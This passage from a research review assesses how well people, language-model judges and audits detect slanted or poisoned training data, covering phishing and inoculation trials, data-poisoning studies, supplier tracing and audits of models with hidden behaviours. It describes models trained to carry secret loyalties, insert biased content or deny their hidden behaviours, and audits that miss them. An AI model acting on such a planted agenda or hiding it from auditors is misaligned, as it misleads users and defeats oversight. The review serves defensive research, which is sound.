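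Egan and colleagues also developed a way to find such a trait without knowing what it is. They have the same teacher write several datasets on different tasks, fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each, and record how the parameters change. The trait should change the parameters in nearly the same way every time, while the changes from learning the skills for each task should vary.

For example, suppose that three datasets move the student by 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 units in the direction of the trait, and by 1, 8 and 15 units in the direction of some skill. The average change is 2 for the trait and 8 for the skill, so an average alone would point mostly at the skill. The method in effect divides each average by its variance:

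trait: 2 / 0.0067 ≈ 300

skill: 8 / 32.7 ≈ 0.24

The trait now stands out. With billions of parameters, the calculation must also account for how changes in different directions vary together, so Egan and colleagues multiply the average change by the inverse of a covariance matrix.

The result is a direction in the model's parameters, which is not enough on its own to identify the trait. To identify it, the researchers exaggerated the change in that direction and read the model's answers. When they exaggerated it enough, the model began to mention the teacher's favourite animal in answers about unrelated subjects. People could then recognise the trait in the altered model's answers, though not in the training data. Removing the same direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance on the tasks.

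The method always produces some direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so a person has to interpret the result. It also assumes that the trait is unrelated to the tasks and affects all the datasets in a similar way. A set of parking answers that mostly end with the opponents' argument might not meet either condition, because the slant is part of what a model learns from those answers.

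## Trials of training, outside lookup and AI assistance

Training, web searches and AI tools can help people detect misleading text, but most of the measured gains are modest, and some nearly disappear outside the laboratory. Nearly all the trials used false claims or phishing emails, so they provide little evidence about text that is accurate but one-sided. Several also measured only how people treated the misleading items, so people who had simply become more suspicious of everything can appear to have become better at detection.

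### Lessons on phishing

*Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (Baki and Verma, 2021) combined ten experiments that compared newly trained people with a control group. Training improved average detection by 0.68 standard deviations for phishing emails and 1.68 for phishing websites (Hedges' g). With an improvement of 0.68, a typical trained person does better than about 75% of the control group.

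Some phishing studies score people only on the attacks, while others also count legitimate messages, so the pooled figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from people becoming more suspicious of all messages. In two studies that grouped people by skill, training helped beginners and intermediates but not experts. Results conflict on how long the benefit lasts. It was gone after four weeks in a study of schoolchildren, while in another study training had no effect after 10 days but did after 63.

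The benefit was much smaller in a real workplace. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed ten simulated phishing emails that a Californian hospital system sent to more than 19,500 employees over eight months. Employees who clicked a link saw one of four kinds of lesson or, in the control group, an error page. On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group.

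The choice of email mattered far more than the training. About 30% of every group fell for a fake message about vacation policy, while about 2% fell for one about an Outlook password. How recently employees had taken the annual security course made no detectable difference.

One reason is that employees barely looked at the lessons. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who had completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later, though they may already have been more careful people. A data project can require its reviewers to finish a lesson and test them on it, so it might do better than the hospital. But the hospital's employees were also busy with other work when the emails arrived, and a reviewer who is rating clarity and tone is similarly not looking for slant.

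### Lessons in manipulation techniques

Psychological inoculation teaches people how manipulation works before they meet it. In the best-known version, a game called Bad News, players learn techniques such as conspiratorial reasoning by spreading their own fake news. In an early test, the game lowered belief in false tweets, but the test used 18 false tweets and only three true ones, too few to show whether players had simply become more suspicious of tweets in general.

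In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (2023), Graham, Skov and colleagues repeated the test with 24 false tweets and eight true ones. Across four replications, 353 students played either Bad News or Tetris. Among Bad News players, belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true tweets by 0.51. They did not get better at telling the two apart. *How Effective Are Gamified Inoculation Interventions?* (2023), a reanalysis of earlier studies of Bad News and a similar game, reached the same conclusion.

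A larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), reached a different conclusion. It reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious in general. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis, which covered only eight studies. One of Simchon's co-authors, Sander van der Linden, helped develop Bad News, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

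*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* combined 42 studies and found that inoculation made false information seem less credible (by 0.36 standard deviations) and true information more credible (by 0.20). General suspicion would have lowered the credibility of both, so the average inoculation lesson probably helps people tell true from false information a little better, even if the game Bad News mostly adds suspicion.

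Results still vary across individual trials. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* reports that a game about vaccines improved discernment in three trials with 2,326 participants. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, a lesson on accuracy improved judgments of only one of four kinds of climate statement, and only by 0.11 standard deviations.

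For a reviewer who does not know what agenda to expect, training is most useful if it also helps with techniques it did not cover. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* tested whether the game Bad News does this, using false stories that had spread on social media. The game improved players' resistance by 0.37 standard deviations when a story used a technique from the game, but by only 0.10 when it did not. Training on loaded language might therefore do little to help a reviewer notice an example that misleads by omission.

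Broader lessons might transfer better. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) derived 13 groups of persuasion strategies from 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. They then assigned 749 American adults to one of four briefings or to none. The full briefing included an explanation of the strategies, practice on three claims with feedback, and a reminder that a persuasive technique does not make a claim false. Participants then rated the believability of 20 claims, including 13 false ones written by GPT-4o.

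The full briefing widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, which was not statistically significant. The gap widened by 0.42 points for claims about unfamiliar topics (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) and by close to zero for familiar ones. Belief in true claims did not fall. On a secondary measure, the chance of ranking a true claim above a false one rose from 76% to 80%, equivalent to d' rising from about 1.0 to 1.2.

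Participants who were briefed on strategies named one in only 4.1% of their explanations for false claims, compared with 1.3% for those who weren't briefed. Briefed participants were also less likely to finish the study (85%, against 92% of the others), so those who remained may have been unusually motivated.

### How long the lessons last

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, followed 11,759 people across five experiments. A short text about climate misinformation had an effect of 0.74 standard deviations immediately, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. The effect of the game Bad News fell faster, from 0.78 immediately to 0.24 after nine days, when it was no longer statistically significant. Video lessons could remain effective for a month.

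How long the effects lasted depended mainly on how much people remembered. When participants read the climate text again after about a week, the effect at 29 days was 0.48, although the difference from a single reading was not statistically significant. The text experiment measured beliefs about whether scientists agree on climate change, and the main Bad News results cover only ratings of misleading posts. These figures show how long people resist misinformation, but not how long any improvement in telling misleading content from accurate content lasts.

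A general lesson may also fail to protect readers from a particular slanted text. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT write a one-sided article in favour of trickle-down economics. Some participants first read a passage explaining why AI-generated text can be biased or false. They trusted AI-generated text less afterwards, but the article influenced their reasoning about as much as other people's. Correcting the article's specific claims did reduce its influence. These experiments measured persuasion rather than detection, but they suggest that a reviewer needs information about the subject as well as a reason to be suspicious.

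### Searching outside the text

Professional fact-checkers get such information by leaving the page they are judging. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew observed 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates as they evaluated websites. The historians and students tended to stay on a site and read it closely, and official-looking names and logos often misled them. The fact-checkers soon opened new browser tabs to find out who was behind the site and what others said about it, and they reached better-supported conclusions in less time.

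Searching online to evaluate a false news article can also make people more likely to believe it. Aslett and colleagues reported this effect across five experiments in *Nature* in 2024. In the first experiment, searching made people about 19% more likely to rate false articles as true. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sources.

Both findings can be true because the two groups searched differently. The fact-checkers investigated the source and chose carefully among the search results. Many of Aslett and colleagues' participants looked up the story itself, sometimes by pasting in its headline. When a false story is new, that kind of search may mostly return other sites that repeat it. The Global Disinformation Index found that chatbots repeated Kremlin-aligned claims on topics that also had little reliable coverage.

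Lateral reading is harder with training data because an example usually comes without an author or web address to investigate. The reviewer of the parking answer can still look up the claim that Carrow lost a third of its shops. If she searches for that sentence, she may find only material from the campaign that invented it. She would do better to look for an independent count of Carrow's shops.

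Searching would expose an omission only if she looked for something that is not in the answer, such as the case for parking charges.

### Pooling ordinary readers' judgments

Groups of untrained readers can sometimes match experts at judging accuracy. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Allen and colleagues showed Americans the headlines and opening sentences of 207 articles that Facebook had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched the full articles. The average ratings of small, politically balanced groups of laypeople agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. The fact-checkers often disagreed, so this standard was less demanding than it may sound.

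A later test at Google DeepMind was closer to data review. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 crowdworkers, who could search the web, check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Individual verdicts matched labels from high-quality human raters 75.1% of the time, rising to 80.6% for majority votes drawn from an average of 5.5 verdicts per sentence.

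Pooling helped because most crowdworkers judged most sentences correctly, but they may not do so when the slant is subtle. Reviewers in a politically balanced group should at least not all doubt the same side, but people may not divide by party over a hidden advertisement or an obscure local dispute.

### Language models as judges

A language model can read every example in a dataset, which people cannot. Srivastav and colleagues tested how well models recognise their ten categories of hidden intention. They used the same set of deliberately overt examples that their human annotators had checked a sample of, and half of the answers contained a hidden intention. The model acting as judge received either a description of the category to look for or only a general instruction to look for manipulation. The researchers also tested three models with all ten definitions at once.

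The table shows average results for four of the judges. d' and precision are calculated from the average rates, so they are approximate.

| Judge | What it was told | Slanted answers flagged | Clean answers flagged | d' | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | The category | 88% | 10% | 2.5 | 8.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | All ten categories | 91% | 29% | 1.9 | 3.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | No category | 80% | 19% | 1.7 | 4.1% |
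| GPT-5.4 | The category | 82% | 11% | 2.1 | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | All ten categories | 82% | 21% | 1.7 | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | No category | 73% | 10% | 1.9 | 6.9% |
| o3 | The category | 78% | 10% | 2.1 | 7.3% |
| o3 | All ten categories | 67% | 13% | 1.6 | 4.9% |
| o3 | No category | 48% | 3% | 1.8 | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | The category | 93% | 15% | 2.5 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | No category | 98% | 66% | 1.6 | 1.5% |

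All four judges were worse at telling slanted answers from clean ones when they did not know the category. Without that information, o3 missed more than half of the slanted answers, while Claude Opus 4 flagged two-thirds of the clean ones. Their d' values are similar, so they differed mostly in how readily they flagged answers.

Srivastav and colleagues conclude that supplying all ten definitions helps, because it improved the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of targets caught. But when half of the items are bad, F1 can rise just because a judge flags more items. Measured by d', only GPT-4.1 did better with the definitions, and the other two models did slightly worse. A long list of possible faults may mainly lead a judge to flag more items.

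Precision is poor in every row. If 1% of answers were slanted, 86% to 99% of flags would be wrong. If 0.1% were slanted, even o3's precision without a category would fall to 1.6%. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been justified, because an answer could contain a hidden intention other than the one the researchers planted, but that would not explain the misses.

Stronger models may do better. Without a category, GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 but missed more slanted answers, for a small overall gain in d'. The study did not include the later models that now lead the field. More reasoning did not reliably help, and QwQ-32B's written reasoning often gave harmless explanations for manipulative answers.

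Small classifiers trained on known examples were less suited to detecting an unknown agenda. Their F1 scores fell below 0.15 for several categories when the same kind of manipulation appeared in an unfamiliar context.

Propaganda in news and social media posts is harder for models to recognise than these overt examples. Kmainasi and colleagues asked models whether short texts contained any of 23 propaganda techniques. On English texts, GPT-5 had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for propaganda and clean text) of 0.66, while a coin flip scored 0.47. A much smaller model that they trained on labelled examples scored 0.74. The annotators often disagreed about the labels, so even a perfect judge could not have matched them all.

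Telling an AI judge to be suspicious can have the same side effect as it does in people. *Beyond Belief* (2026) tested warnings and examples of misinformation on three open models and found that most changed the models' readiness to doubt claims more than their ability to tell true from false. Guo and colleagues found something similar in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Teaching it persuasion strategies lowered its belief in true claims but not in false ones. Adding the reminder that persuasion is not proof of falsehood improved its judgments of both.

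That reminder suits the task of judging whether claims are true, but judging slant requires a different instruction, because persuasive wording can itself be the fault even when every claim is true.

### People working with an AI system

Jain and colleagues also tested whether people and an AI system do better together. They trained a model to search the web, select quotations and judge each sentence. On its own, it was right 87.7% of the time. It was much less accurate when its confidence was low, so the researchers gave people the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence and accepted the model's judgment on the rest. Using the people's majority vote on those 280 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, higher than either the model or the people achieved alone.

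The researchers then showed each group a different amount of the model's work. On the uncertain sentences, people without help were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw the search results and selected quotations, but not the model's reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. This evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model's hidden verdict was correct, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong.

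People who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict were right about 85% of the time when the model was right. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unassisted people, even though the screen warned them that the model could be mistaken. This loss roughly cancelled out the gain from the cases where the model was right.

In a further round, the researchers gathered more verdicts from people who saw only the evidence. Combining their majority vote with the model's confident verdicts raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In the final round, unassisted individuals were right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. Combining their votes with the model's verdicts gave 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer helped, and showing people the model's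 reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

Another trial found that people follow wrong advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two preferred answers to 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. Seeing these answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and had no significant effect when it was wrong. People who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

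Neither trial asked people to label propaganda or bias. Web quotations can show whether Carrow lost its shops, but an assistant that checks only the sentences in an answer would find support for every line of the version that omits the supporters' case. The assistant would also have to look for missing arguments, which Jain and colleagues did not test.

### Ranking the measures for an unknown agenda

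The method with the best experimental support is to show reviewers relevant evidence without a verdict and pool several of their judgments. Jain and colleagues tested it on real model answers. It does not require anyone to guess the agenda in advance. Its main limit is that it exposes false claims but not slant in general.

The most promising way to catch omissions is to make reviewers list the arguments on each side before they give a verdict. A similar exercise helped Palomino and colleagues' crowdworkers more than any lookup or AI tool helped people in these trials, but this was a single experiment on short texts. Reviewers would also have to recognise that a subject has two sides, which they might not do with a product recommendation.

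Using a language model to screen for manipulation in general ranks next. It is the only measure here that researchers tested directly against an unspecified agenda, and some models caught most of the overt examples. But so many of its flags would be wrong that reviewers could use it only to pick examples for closer reading. Given what happened when people saw an AI system's verdicts, showing reviewers the relevant passage and evidence would probably be safer than showing them the model's conclusion.

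Training reviewers to recognise manipulation techniques ranks lower because it helps little with techniques it does not cover, and it has to be repeated. It is more useful once a project knows what to look for. Practice on slanted text may work better than a general lesson, since in Hinterreiter and colleagues' test, people who had practised with a visual aid found more of the biased words.

The case for using unguided web searches and routine awareness courses is the weakest. Searching can make people more likely to believe a false claim, and the hospital's phishing lessons prevented fewer than two clicks for every 100 emails.

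## What these detection rates mean for a data pipeline

If reviewers notice slant as rarely as unwarned readers do, they will remove only a small part of a dataset's slant even if they read all of it. Their review can still reveal that something is wrong, and if the source of each example is recorded, the team can then remove far more slant than the reviewers noticed.

### One reader for each example

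Suppose, for illustration, that a project has 100,000 fine-tuning examples, of which 250 are slanted, and its reviewer flags 15% of the slanted examples and 5% of the clean ones. The 15% comes from Salvi and colleagues' study, in which 14.6% of unwarned shoppers noticed bias under subtle persuasion. The 5% is an assumption that favours the reviewer, since 10.7% of the shoppers who saw neutral descriptions also reported bias. The two rates give a d' of about 0.6, which means a weak ability to recognise slant, and a c of about 1.3, which means a strong reluctance to flag it.

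Many projects would check a random sample instead of reading everything. In a sample of 5,000, each example has a 0.25% chance of being slanted, and the reviewer has a 15% chance of flagging it if it is. The probability that she flags at least one slanted example is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.0025 × 0.15)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 85%

A sample of about 8,000 would raise this to 95%. But in the sample of 5,000 she would also flag about 250 clean examples. She could not detect the slant from the number of flags, because a sample of the same size from an entirely clean dataset would also produce about 250, give or take 15. Someone would have to check every flag against better evidence to find the one or two that were correct. If that person recognised slant only half the time, the chance of confirming at least one slanted example would fall to 61%.

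A reviewer who read all 100,000 examples once would catch about 38 slanted ones and miss about 212. The reviewer would also wrongly flag about 5,000 clean examples, so only one flag in 134 would be right. If the project deleted everything the reviewer flagged, it would lose 5% of its clean data, and the slanted share of the dataset would fall only from 0.25% to 0.22%.

### Three readers for each example

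The table shows the results if three people read every example independently and the project acts on either a majority vote or any single flag. The lower half repeats the calculation for reviewers who catch 80% of slanted examples with the same false alarm rate. Their d' would be about 2.5, similar to GPT-4.1's when Srivastav and colleagues told it which category of manipulation to look for.

| Hit rate of each reader | Rule | Slanted examples caught | Slanted examples left | Clean examples flagged | Flags to check per slanted example caught |
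|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | One reader | 38 | 212 | 4,990 | 134 |
| 15% | Majority of three | 15 | 235 | 720 | 49 |
| 15% | Any of three | 96 | 154 | 14,230 | 148 |
| 80% | One reader | 200 | 50 | 4,990 | 26 |
| 80% | Majority of three | 224 | 26 | 720 | 4 |
| 80% | Any of three | 248 | 2 | 14,230 | 58 |

If each reader catches 15% of the slanted examples, a majority vote catches about 6%, because most readers will usually miss any given one. Acting on any single flag catches about 39%, but it also raises the false alarm rate to about 14%. The project would then pay for 300,000 readings and 14,000 checks, and still train on more than half of the slanted examples.

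At 80%, the majority vote catches more slanted examples than one reader would and removes most of the false alarms, so someone could realistically check every flag. Improving individual reviewers therefore helps more than adding reviewers, and how good they are also determines which voting rule makes sense.

The good results in the lower half assume that reviewers make independent mistakes. Epping and colleagues warn that annotators who work under similar conditions tend to err in the same direction. Suppose the 80% reviewers all miss the same 40 slanted examples, perhaps because these leave out one side's case, and each reviewer catches about 95% of the other 210. The average hit rate is still 80%, but adding more reviewers would not catch those 40. A majority of three would catch 209 slanted examples instead of 224, and acting on any flag would catch 210 instead of 248.

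Shared blind spots have a different effect at a 15% detection rate. Suppose 50 of the slanted examples are obvious enough that each reader catches three-quarters of them, and nobody recognises the other 200. A majority vote would catch 42, many more than the 15 in the table, but no number of readers could catch more than 50.

### Finding a problem without removing it

A review can therefore show that a dataset contains slant and still leave most of it in place. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found a similar gap with a language model as the reviewer. They trained models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but to behave normally otherwise. They drew 100 random conversations from each training set and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each one was.

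When 12.5% of the training set was tampered with, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were bad. When about 3% was, one of the three top-rated conversations was bad. Lamerton and Roger point out that one such conversation is enough to start an investigation. But a sample of 100 would contain about 12 bad conversations at the higher rate and three at the lower, so the top rating probably caught fewer than half of them. The bad conversations were also extreme, and a model that detects incitement may not detect subtler bias, such as a slanted answer about parking.

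The harm the remaining examples do depends on what they teach. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed that a small, fixed number of documents can alter a model, however much clean text surrounds them. About 250 documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. In fine-tuning, too, the number of bad examples mattered much more than their share, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

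These experiments used simple triggered behaviours, such as producing gibberish after a particular phrase. They did not test slant, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more data. We therefore don't know whether the 250 slanted examples in the worked dataset would be enough to affect a model, but a project can't assume that a small share of bad data is harmless.

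Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues tested something much closer to slant in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026). They mixed pretraining data with short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as one carmaker over another. They measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. The table gives results for their largest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters.

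| Share of pretraining text that was slanted | Favoured the promoted company after pretraining | Favoured it after fine-tuning on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

In the middle column, cutting the slanted text by 90%, from 0.1% to 0.01%, made almost no difference to the shift, and cutting it by 99% still left more than half of the shift. A review that removed 15% of such text would probably have no measurable effect.

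The last column is more reassuring, since most of the effect disappeared after fine-tuning on clean data. When Graf and colleagues wrote the slanted text as ordinary prose, without question-and-answer labels, none of the effect remained in the largest model. But in the worked dataset, the slanted examples are in the fine-tuning data, so there may be no later clean training to weaken their effect. *PoisonForge* (2026) describes how a small number of fine-tuning examples can make a model insert biased content whenever it performs one kind of task, without a trigger phrase, while behaving normally on others.

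False beliefs seem to depend more on the share of bad data. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued pretraining existing models on data that included false statements. The models preferred the false answer 5% to 9% of the time when a tenth of the data was poisoned, and 27% to 33% when half was. If the same held for slanted examples, removing some of them would help, but a project rarely knows which pattern applies to the slant in its data.

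### Tracing examples to their source

If a project records who supplied each example, it can use one confirmed case to find and remove many others. Suppose 100 suppliers each contributed 1,000 examples to the worked dataset, and one of them supplied all 250 slanted ones. The sample review would catch about two slanted examples, both from that supplier. The project could then reread that supplier's work closely, or discard it all and lose 750 clean examples. Either would take far less work than having three people read the whole dataset.

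Automatic filters are a poor substitute for such a record, at least for one kind of tampering. Developers sometimes fine-tune models on conversations that members of the public submit, and some of these may be malicious. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested several methods for filtering out malicious conversations. The best had an F1 score of only 0.378 and missed most of the malicious conversations. These were designed to make a model reveal other people's data, so the score is weak evidence of how well filters would catch slant.

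According to *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), the preference dataset MultiPref identifies each annotator by a unique code, but HelpSteer2 does not. A reviewer who finds a suspicious judgment in HelpSteer2 therefore can't use the published data to look up the same person's other work. To estimate how reliable HelpSteer2's annotators were, the researchers used the annotations' index numbers in place of annotator identities, which they acknowledge may add noise.

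A web address also does not identify everyone who wrote on the page. Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a public web crawl. Data filters usually judge a page as a whole, so a stranger's comment can enter a dataset as part of an article from a respectable site. Graf and colleagues suggest handling comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page from different dates, but they did not test how well these measures would work.

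Even complete records of who supplied each example won't identify the source of a slant if one person controls several accounts, or if an honest supplier passes on someone else's slanted text. They also don't help if the slant comes from the project itself, such as from instructions that steer every contributor toward the same sources, because then no supplier stands out.

### Comparing suppliers

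Records also make flags useful when nobody has time to check them. Suppose reviewers read the whole dataset in the worked example once, at the 15% hit rate. A supplier of 1,000 clean examples would receive about 50 flags, with a standard deviation of about seven. The supplier of the 250 slanted examples would receive about 75, half of them wrong. That is more than three standard deviations above the average for a clean supplier, who would rarely get so many by chance. The project could identify the supplier to investigate without knowing which flags were right.

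The comparison works only if slant makes up a large part of one supplier's work. With 20 suppliers of 5,000 examples each, a clean supplier would get about 250 flags, give or take 15, and the slanted one would get 275. At least one of the 19 clean suppliers would often get as many. Reviewers with an 80% hit rate would give the slanted supplier about 440 flags, so better reviewers help here too. The calculation also assumes that every supplier's clean work gets false flags at the same rate. Suppliers who write about politics will probably get more than those who write about cooking, so a project should compare suppliers who answered similar questions and distribute their work randomly among reviewers.

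Projects already use comparisons like this to find careless workers. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) had eight workers label each Reddit post for its stance on Brexit. Agreement in the first two batches was lower than expected, and the researchers found that several of the most productive workers were not reading the posts. All the workers had passed the usual screening on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, with at least 1,000 completed tasks and 98% approval. The researchers then discarded the work of anyone who agreed with the majority of the other seven less than 25% of the time.

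*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes checks on both groups of annotators and individuals. Annotators worked in groups of 500 who shared a country and language, and a group could not begin the main work until it passed at least 85% of its attention tests. The project also removed more than 350 individuals, some for copying and pasting their feedback.

These checks catch people who do poor work, but someone with an agenda might work carefully. An annotator who pushed a view in 5% of her labels and was accurate in the rest would still agree with the majority most of the time. A minimum agreement rate of 25% would never catch her, and a higher one would mostly remove people who honestly hold unusual opinions.

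Removing annotators can also change what a dataset teaches. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined people's judgments of how harmful various texts were. Excluding the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts and raised the average harm rating, because those annotators tended to rate texts as less harmful. Their demographic backgrounds and political views explained almost none of the inconsistency, and the researchers conclude that it cannot be explained simply by "bad annotators". A project that removes outliers to protect its data from slant should therefore check which way the removal has shifted its labels overall.

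### Counting positions across a topic

Counting can reveal slant that no single example contains. The method requires a list of disputed questions and a classifier that labels each example as supporting a position, opposing it or neither. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, applied it to eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare, in six training datasets. They scored each dataset's stance on an issue as

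stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

The score runs from −1 to 1. If 400 parking answers end with the supporters' argument and 600 with the opponents', it is −0.2.

They also classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In a fine-tuning dataset for the model Olmo 3, they found 3,289 left-leaning documents and 523 right-leaning ones among 144,927, a ratio of more than six to one. The ratio does not show that anyone deliberately slanted the dataset or that any document in it is unfair.

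The stances in the data closely matched those of the models, with an average correlation of 0.88 across seven model-dataset pairs. Ceron and colleagues measured the models' stances by asking them whether they agreed with 239 statements from European voting advice websites, using 72 versions of each prompt. Each correlation is based on only eight issues, though, and does not prove that the data caused the models' views.

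A count can still show an imbalance when the classifier makes a fair number of mistakes. If it assigned one in five parking answers to the wrong side, the split of 600 to 400 would look like 560 to 440, still nearly four standard deviations from an even split. Errors that mostly affect one side are more serious. Ceron and colleagues used a classifier for political leaning that, on a test set of news articles, recognised 75% of right-leaning articles but only 59% of left-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger than they report.

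Someone still has to choose which questions to count answers for. If all 250 slanted examples were about parking charges, and another 750 answers on the subject were evenly divided, the count would be 625 to 375 and the slant would be obvious. Counting would not reveal the same 250 examples if they were spread over 250 subjects, because each subject's count would change by only one.

It is also hard to say what mix of stances a dataset should have. Ceron and colleagues do not argue for equal numbers of examples for each position on every issue, since some positions have little support or violate other people's rights. Comparing datasets does not solve this, because a lean they all share looks normal. The four pretraining datasets in the study had almost the same pattern of stances, with an average correlation of 0.96.

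The same difficulty applies to material that someone has removed. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) notes that nearly all research on tampering with training data concerns adding or changing text rather than deleting it. A count could reveal missing material, but only if the project kept an earlier copy of the data or knew roughly how much to expect.

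### Testing the trained model

The last chance to notice slant is after training, in the model's own answers. Checking them may be the only way to detect traits passed on through subliminal learning, because a reader can't see those traits in the training examples. The answers also reflect the combined effect of all the examples, so a tendency too faint to see in any one of them may become visible.

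Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (*Localize-and-Detect*, 2026) developed a test for biased content that compares a fine-tuned model with the model it started from. They first give both models prompts from 141 kinds of task and find the three kinds on which the models' next-token predictions differ most. They then collect both models' answers to those tasks and look for words or short phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the original's. If one appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers, the test reports a problem.

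The researchers tried this on 216 models fine-tuned with 10 to 50 bad examples for every 1,000 good ones. Detection correlated closely with how strongly the bad examples had affected the model, and the test flagged few clean models. It would probably catch a fine-tuned model that recommended the Parkova app in most of its answers about parking. It would miss a model that recommended the app in a tenth of those answers, or one that always gave the opponents' case in different words. The tester also needs the original model and a list of tasks that includes the affected one.

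More open-ended tests miss many hidden behaviours. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of the investigations, or 58.0% when the agent had the most useful extra tool. The agent reliably found behaviours that showed up in ordinary answers, such as flattery. It did worse when models had learned the behaviour from sample conversations, which resemble fine-tuning examples, than when they had learned it from documents describing it.

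It is hard to say whether slant from a real dataset would be easier to find. The researchers trained their models to deny the behaviour, which a few slanted examples would not normally do. But half of the sample conversations in the initial training showed the behaviour, compared with 0.25% of the examples in the worked dataset, so the behaviour was probably much stronger in their models than slant from a real dataset would be.

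Knowing what to look for also helps when testing a finished model. When Lamerton and Roger questioned their models without knowing which politician the models favoured, none of their standard tests exposed the loyalty. When they knew the name, the most successful test exposed it in 17% of attempts. Haiku had found bad conversations in the training data without knowing whom they favoured, so in this case, reading a sample of the data was more useful than testing the finished model.
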